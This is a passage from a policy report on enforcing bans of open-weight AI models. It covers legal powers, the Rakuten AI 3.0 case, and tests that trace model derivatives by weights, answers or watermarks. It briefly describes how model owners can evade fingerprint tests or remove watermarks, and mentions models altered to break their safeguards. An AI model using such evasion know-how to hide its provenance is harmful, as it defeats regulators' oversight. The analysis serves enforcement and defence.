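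The Commission doesn't need to show that a foreign adversary is involved, so it could act against Meta's Llama and Moonshot's Kimi on the same terms, whereas Executive Order 13873 could never be used against Llama. But the Commission's power depends on having a provider to give orders to. Moonshot could take its files off Hugging Face if the Commission told it to, but it couldn't recall the copies on other people's machines, and an American order would have the same limit.

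| Power | What it could reach | Main legal weakness against open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export rules | Unpublished weights that leave the country or go to foreign nationals | They exclude published software and don't cover imports |
| Entity List | Goods, software and technical data sent to the listed developer | A download goes the other way |
| "Is informed" letter | A named model that one American company controls | Remote use may not be an export, and published weights are outside the rules |
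| Emergency economic powers | Payments, licences and services involving a sanctioned developer | The exemption for informational materials, and doubt that a free copy is still the developer's property |
| Executive Order 13873 | Sale, hosting, installation and possibly use of a foreign adversary's technology | It requires a foreign interest in the property and has the same exemption for informational materials |
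| New statute modelled on the TikTok law | Hosts and download sites throughout the country | Local weights send no data abroad, and a law that names a company must not be a punishment |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A named model's provider, whatever its nationality | The provider can't recall copies, and may have little business in Europe |

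## Finding copies and modified versions of a banned model

Somebody has to find the banned model, whatever legal power a government uses. This is easy when a supplier names the model in a contract, but very hard when someone unknown has modified a copy and renamed it. How well a ban works therefore depends on who holds the copy and what an inspector can examine.

### Who can check what

A ban is easiest to enforce in government purchasing because the buyer sets the terms. An agency can refuse to sign a contract until the supplier has listed every model in its product and provided the weights for testing. A supplier that lies risks losing the contract and facing a fraud case. Checking which models the supplier's own suppliers use is harder. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes tracking other companies' uses of DeepSeek as a major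 challenge.

There are few large cloud companies, they have a lot to lose, and they know which models they offer in their own catalogues. But when customers rent machines and load their own software, the provider can see how many chips they rent but usually not which model they are running, and many customers pay for that privacy. Kimi K3 needs about 64 chips, so a provider could question anyone who rents that many, but most of those customers would be using them for something else.

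Download sites such as Hugging Face hold the model files, so they can examine a model's name, description, settings and weights. But Casper and colleagues report that such platforms struggle to reliably find models that break their rules, partly because users can upload thousands of new models in a day. Many uploaders help by naming the model they started from, and Hugging Face has a field for this, but a ban would give some of them a reason to leave it blank.

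A copy that a business runs internally is harder to find than one behind a public chatbot, which anyone can question. Only employees see an internal tool, so a regulator would need the power to inspect the business or a tip from someone inside. But businesses keep records and employ lawyers, and many would obey a ban even if nobody checked.

Copies held by individuals are the hardest to find. The police normally need a warrant to search a private computer, and a downloaded model gives them no reason to ask for one. They would mostly find banned models while investigating something else.

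### Why a file hash finds only exact copies

The simplest check uses a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. A site can calculate the hash of every upload and compare it with a list of hashes from banned files. Two different files are so unlikely to share a hash that a match is practically proof of an exact copy. At one gigabyte per second, hashing all 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 26 minutes.

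A hash doesn't measure similarity. If one weight out of 2.8 trillion changes, the file that contains it gets a completely different hash, and comparing the two hashes doesn't show that the files are nearly the same. Fine-tuning, compression and merging all change the weights, so a list of hashes misses every derivative. It can even miss an unchanged model saved in a different file format.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

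A model's settings can reveal more than its hash can. On March 17, 2026, the Japanese internet company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme had paid part of the training cost. The company said it had built the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community", but did not name any model from that community.

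Users found the missing name within a day. Open models normally come with a configuration file, which software uses to load the weights. According to the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, Rakuten's file gave the model type as "deepseek_v3" and listed 61 layers and an internal width of 7,168, the same as in DeepSeek V3. Rakuten's own description listed 671 billion parameters, which is also DeepSeek V3's size.

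Some users had already become suspicious because of the model's answers about disputed islands and Japanese war crimes, according to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼* (2026). DeepSeek's licence allows commercial use and modification but requires a copyright notice, which Rakuten added only after users complained. People objected mainly because Rakuten hadn't disclosed that it built its model on DeepSeek V3.

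The configuration file alone is not conclusive because it only describes the model's design. DeepSeek has published that design, so another company could train new weights for it from scratch. The copyright notice and the cost of training such a large model make this much less likely. Comparing the two sets of weights would provide much stronger evidence, and anyone with enough storage could do it because both are public.

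In a similar case in September, the Saudi company HUMAIN presented its M3 model as "100% Saudi", but readers noticed that its total and active parameter counts matched those of MiniMax's M3. The person who had announced it then confirmed that it was based on the Chinese model, according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). Other national projects that use Chinese models include Singapore's Sea-Lion and a Japanese model from the laboratory Abeja, both built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

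An American ban on DeepSeek's models and their derivatives would probably cover Rakuten's model, which the Japanese government helped to pay for. An American company could have installed that model in March without knowing that it contained DeepSeek's weights. A fair ban would punish only people who knew or should have known where a model came from, and would require developers to disclose which models they built theirs from.

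Rakuten's model soon had derivatives of its own. A Hugging Face user called rakuten-junliu published *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a version compressed to four bits per weight. Another user, TylorShine, made *RAI-3.0-R1-VECTOR* by taking the difference between Rakuten's model and a version of DeepSeek V3 and adding it to DeepSeek's R1. TylorShine named all three source models, but if an uploader didn't, an investigator would need to test the model itself.

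### Comparing weights

A provenance test checks whether one model was derived from another. A tester who has both models' weights can look for patterns that survive later training. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually changes them only a little, so many of the original's large-scale patterns remain.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) describes one of the simpler tests. Each layer of a language model contains several large tables of weights. For both the banned model and the suspected copy, the tester measures, for each layer, how widely the weights in one kind of table are spread. The tester then rescales each model's list of measurements so that only the pattern across layers matters, and compares the two lists.

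Suppose the spreads in a four-layer model are 2.0, 3.0, 5.0 and 4.0. A fine-tuned version might have spreads of 2.1, 2.9, 5.1 and 4.0, and an unrelated model might have 4.0, 2.5, 3.0 and 4.5. The correlation between two lists is 1 if they have identical shapes and around 0 if they are unrelated. Here it is 0.997 between the original and the fine-tuned version, and −0.14 between the original and the unrelated model. Real models have dozens of layers, so a close match is much less likely to be a coincidence.

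Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a similar list, in which each entry is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in one table. They tried the method on more than 110 pairs of open models, some unrelated, some from the same series but trained separately at different sizes, and some sharing a base model. Three older weight tests also gave high scores to pairs with a shared base, but two often failed to distinguish models in the same series from unrelated ones, and the third couldn't compare models with different numbers of layers.

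The new method separated these groups much better. An inspector needs to know how two models are related because bans differ in which related models they cover. A ban on one Qwen model and its derivatives would not cover another Qwen model that Alibaba had trained separately, but a ban on Alibaba's models would. Still, 110 pairs is a small sample, and the method might work less well on models whose developers use unfamiliar designs or training methods.

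Other tests run the model and measure what happens inside it. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) recorded how a model's internal activity differed between harmful and harmless requests, then compared that difference across models. The method matched all 76 derivatives in their main experiment to the correct family out of six. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, unrelated models scored below 0.1 and merged models scored about 0.7 to 0.8.

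Two versions altered to break their safeguards still scored about 0.5, even though the method relies on how models refuse. This is encouraging because anyone enforcing a ban aimed at misuse most needs to find uncensored versions. A model with many of its weights deleted scored only about 0.3 against other members of its family.

### Comparing answers

A company that offers a model only through a website or app doesn't have to show anyone the weights. An outside tester can still ask the model questions and compare its answers with those of the banned model. If both make the same unusual mistakes, that is much better evidence that the model is derived from the banned one than shared correct answers, which any good model will give.

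Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) built a test on this idea in *Stemma*. They start with 3,000 multiple-choice questions and keep those to which the original model reliably gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. They pick the best 40 and ask the suspect model each one four times, changing the order of the options each time. In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model agreed with the original on 39 of the 40 questions, while a separately trained Qwen model agreed on 10. On 40 random questions the scores were 32 and 21, so most of the test's ability to tell the two models apart comes from choosing the questions well.

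The main experiment tested 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, the test detected 86 of the 98 related pairs (87.8%). It detected 93.5% in a separate experiment that included models with different instructions or search tools attached, as a business might use them. All the models in the main experiment had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to a model as large as Kimi K3.

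*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, LLMPrint. It searches for about 300 odd-looking prompts that each make the original model slightly more likely to choose one particular word over another. If a suspect model favors the same words much more often than unrelated models do, it is probably a derivative. Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 463 fine-tuned and 230 compressed models made from five originals. Using only the models' answers, LLMPrint detected between 81% and 98% of derivatives, depending on the original and the type of change, and never wrongly flagged more than 1.5% of models that weren't derivatives.

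These results look better than Stemma's, but when Zhang and colleagues ran LLMPrint on their own 770 pairs, it detected only 7.1% of related pairs at a 1% false-alarm rate. They think a change in prompt format explains much of the earlier methods' poor performance. The gap shows how much a published error rate depends on which models the researchers chose and how they prompted them. Zhang and colleagues also had an interest in their own method doing well, so a court should want results from a team that invented neither method.

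| Method | What the tester needs | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Both sets of weights | More than 110 pairs | Clear separation of derivatives from separately trained models |
| Xu and Sheng | Weights that the tester can run | 76 derivatives of six originals | All matched to the right family |
| Hu and colleagues | Answers | 693 derivatives of five originals | 81% to 98% detected, with at most 1.5% false alarms |
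| Stemma | Answers | 770 pairs from 56 models | 87.8% detected, with 1% false alarms |

Models can also resemble one another because they were trained on the same data, even if neither was copied from the other. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the words that 32 open models were inclined to produce in response to 250 prompts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, models that different developers had trained separately on identical data scored 0.48, while fine-tuned versions of the same base model scored 0.39. After a correction for differences in vocabulary, the scores were almost equal, at 0.35 and 0.33. A test like this could therefore misidentify a model as a version of a banned one because both were trained on the same public dataset.

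### When the owner doesn't cooperate

Most of these error rates come from models whose owners weren't trying to hide anything. Stemma's designers assume that the owner hasn't changed the model to defeat the test, and they warn that someone who knew where the questions came from could weaken it. Hu and colleagues did test owners who wanted to avoid detection. Owners who had the exact prompts could escape it completely, but nearly all models remained detectable when the owner knew only the general idea.

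An agency should therefore keep its questions secret before a test, although the accused owner needs to see them afterwards to challenge the result. Writing new questions for each case allows both. Preparing a set takes about four and a half minutes of computing with Stemma and around 60 hours on one chip with LLMPrint, so neither would cost much.

Access is a bigger problem. When only a model's answers are available, LLMPrint sends each of its 300 prompts 100 times, and a service could limit or block those 30,000 requests. Stemma needs only 160 requests. A regulator with the power to demand the weights could use a stronger test, such as *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is designed for cases where an owner fine-tunes, shrinks or merges a model to disguise its origin. It examines the model's attention between the words of a prompt, so the tester has to run the model from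 its weights.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a mark that a developer adds so that people can later recognise a model or its output. In one kind, the software that chooses each word slightly favours certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern in the text. This works for a hosted service, but someone who downloads the weights can run them with software that doesn't add the pattern. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in *International AI Safety Report* that people can remove or forge the marks on AI-generated content with fairly simple changes. If competitors could forge a mark that identified a banned model, they might use it to get an unrelated model banned.

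A watermark built into the weights is more durable. The developer can train the model to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, which works much like a harmless backdoor. The developer can also add a faint pattern to the weights by slightly raising some and lowering others.

Ordinary changes to a model can damage such a pattern even when nobody is trying to remove it. Suppose the developer raises or lowers each weight by 0.001, and a user then compresses the model by rounding every weight to the nearest 0.05. Only about one weight in 50 would round to a different value because of the mark. Averaging the model's weights with those of an unmarked model would halve the mark, and fine-tuning changes weights regardless of the mark. A faint pattern across billions of weights may still be detectable after one such change. But Casper and colleagues report that common modifications can make current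 watermarks undetectable, and that even the more robust ones remain vulnerable to distillation or a combination of changes.

Watermarks also work only if the developer adds them before release. Moonshot has little reason to help American officials find copies of its models, and nobody can add a mark to the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have. Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for 16 widely used open models, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss, and found no mention of any method for tracing the models after release.

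### Distilled and merged models

A distilled model contains none of its teacher's weights, so tests that compare weights can't identify it as a derivative. A legislature could still treat it as a derivative, and whether it should depends on the reason for the ban. If the concern is a dangerous ability or a hidden flaw, officials can test the distilled model for it directly, since distillation doesn't always pass on a teacher's faults. A concern about users' data doesn't apply to a distilled model running on an American server.

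Provenance tests can easily mislead people about distillation. One of the models Xu and Sheng examined was a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. It scored between 0.53 and 0.63 against most other Llama derivatives, which correctly reflects where its weights came from, but the comparison does not detect R1's contribution. An inspector looking for DeepSeek's influence could run this test, identify the model as a Llama derivative and wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had nothing to do with it.

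Comparing two models' answers might reveal that one was trained on the other's output, since a student model can copy its teacher's mistakes. But the TokenPrint results suggest that shared training data can produce the same resemblance. A developer who trained on web pages containing a chatbot's answers might produce a model that resembles the chatbot without ever querying it. A resemblance may therefore be a reason to investigate. For now, though, proof of deliberate distillation has to come mainly from account logs and training records, so a ban on every distilled model would be nearly impossible to enforce.

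Merged models pose a similar problem, because they can have several parents and most tests look for only one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead lists likely ancestors and is designed to include all the true ones at least 95% of the time. When 50 candidates included two real ancestors, the method found both in 96% of cases and listed 2.1 models on average. But the models tested were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and the guarantee mainly limits how often the method misses a real ancestor. A law would also have to specify how much of a banned model a merged one may contain, and Casper and colleagues say that the problem of measuring each parent's share is still unsolved.

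### Searching two million models

Even an accurate test produces many false positives when few of the models it checks are derivatives of a banned one. Suppose a site hosts two million models and 1% of them, or 20,000, are derivatives. A test that detects 95% of derivatives will find 19,000 and miss 1,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 1,980,000 models, it will add 19,800 false positives. Just over half of the 38,800 flagged models would then not be derivatives.

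Reviewing each flagged model for an hour would occupy about 20 people for a year. Automatic removal would be cheaper but would hurt thousands of people who had done nothing wrong. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,000 for 95% of the flagged models to be real derivatives.

Existing experiments are too small to show that any test is this good. Stemma's main experiment included 672 pairs of unrelated models. A test that raised no false alarms on that many pairs could still plausibly have a true false-alarm rate as high as 0.45%, which would mean nearly 9,000 wrongly flagged models on this site.

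Running a second test on the flagged models would help a lot if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. With the same error rates, the second test would flag 18,050 of the derivatives and only 198 of the non-derivatives, so 99% of the models flagged twice would be derivatives. But both tests might wrongly flag a model that resembles the banned one because of shared training data. If the second test flagged 30% of the remaining non-derivatives, the figure would fall to 75%. A weight test combined with an answer test would probably work better than two answer tests.

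The result also depends on how common derivatives are. If 150,000 of the two million models were derivatives, roughly as many as the whole Qwen family has, the original test would be correct about 89% of the time. The site would have far more models to remove, and many more lawful users would lose models they relied on.

Casper and colleagues say that working out how all the models on a platform are related would take millions of comparisons. Enforcing a ban on one model would take less computing power, because each upload needs to be compared only with the banned model. Stemma typically takes 38 seconds per comparison, so checking two million models would take 100 chips about nine days, or longer if many of the models were large. Checking new uploads after that would take fairly little computing power.

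Provenance tests are much more useful when there is already reason to suspect a particular model. If the configuration file and the company's silence suggest a 50% chance that a model is a derivative, a positive result from the same test raises the probability to about 99%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that nobody should enforce a rule based on Stemma's score alone, and Qiu and colleagues treat such tests as a first screen before experts investigate. An accused developer should be able to answer with training logs and early versions of the weights, which are hard to produce for a model someone else trained.

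### Copies that survive removal

By the time a download site removes a model, other accounts may already host many modified versions. Among the uncensored models that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face, compressed copies outnumbered originals by more than two to one, and copies remained elsewhere after one large account disappeared. Another account has re-posted Rakuten's model, which nobody had banned, with Rakuten's own description.

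These examples show that copies survive, but not how quickly a banned model comes back or how many people then use it. Both probably depend partly on the model's size. An uncompressed model with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, so a hobbyist can easily keep it and repost it. Few people will store Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes just in case, but the companies and governments able to run it can easily afford the storage.

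Download sites could slow re-uploading by sharing lists of hashes of the banned model's files, as internet companies already do for known images of child abuse. This would block exact copies on participating sites but miss modified versions. A site in a country without the ban could keep offering the model, though fewer people would reach it through search results and links from popular tools.

A ban can achieve something even when copies survive, because most businesses obey the law. Suppose 10,000 American businesses and 100 criminal groups have a model, and a ban persuades 95% of the businesses but only 5% of the criminal groups to delete it. That leaves 500 businesses and 95 criminal groups with copies. If the model has a backdoor, the ban has protected 9,500 businesses from it. If the danger is that criminals will use the model to attack others, the ban has achieved very little.

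A ban would also slow adoption of the banned model among companies that hadn't yet chosen one. Banks and insurers would avoid it, cloud companies would stop offering it, and fewer programmers would write software for it. The developer would lose American customers and some of the income that pays for its next model. After a year or two, most businesses would prefer something newer, so the surviving copies would matter less to the market, though not necessarily to attackers.
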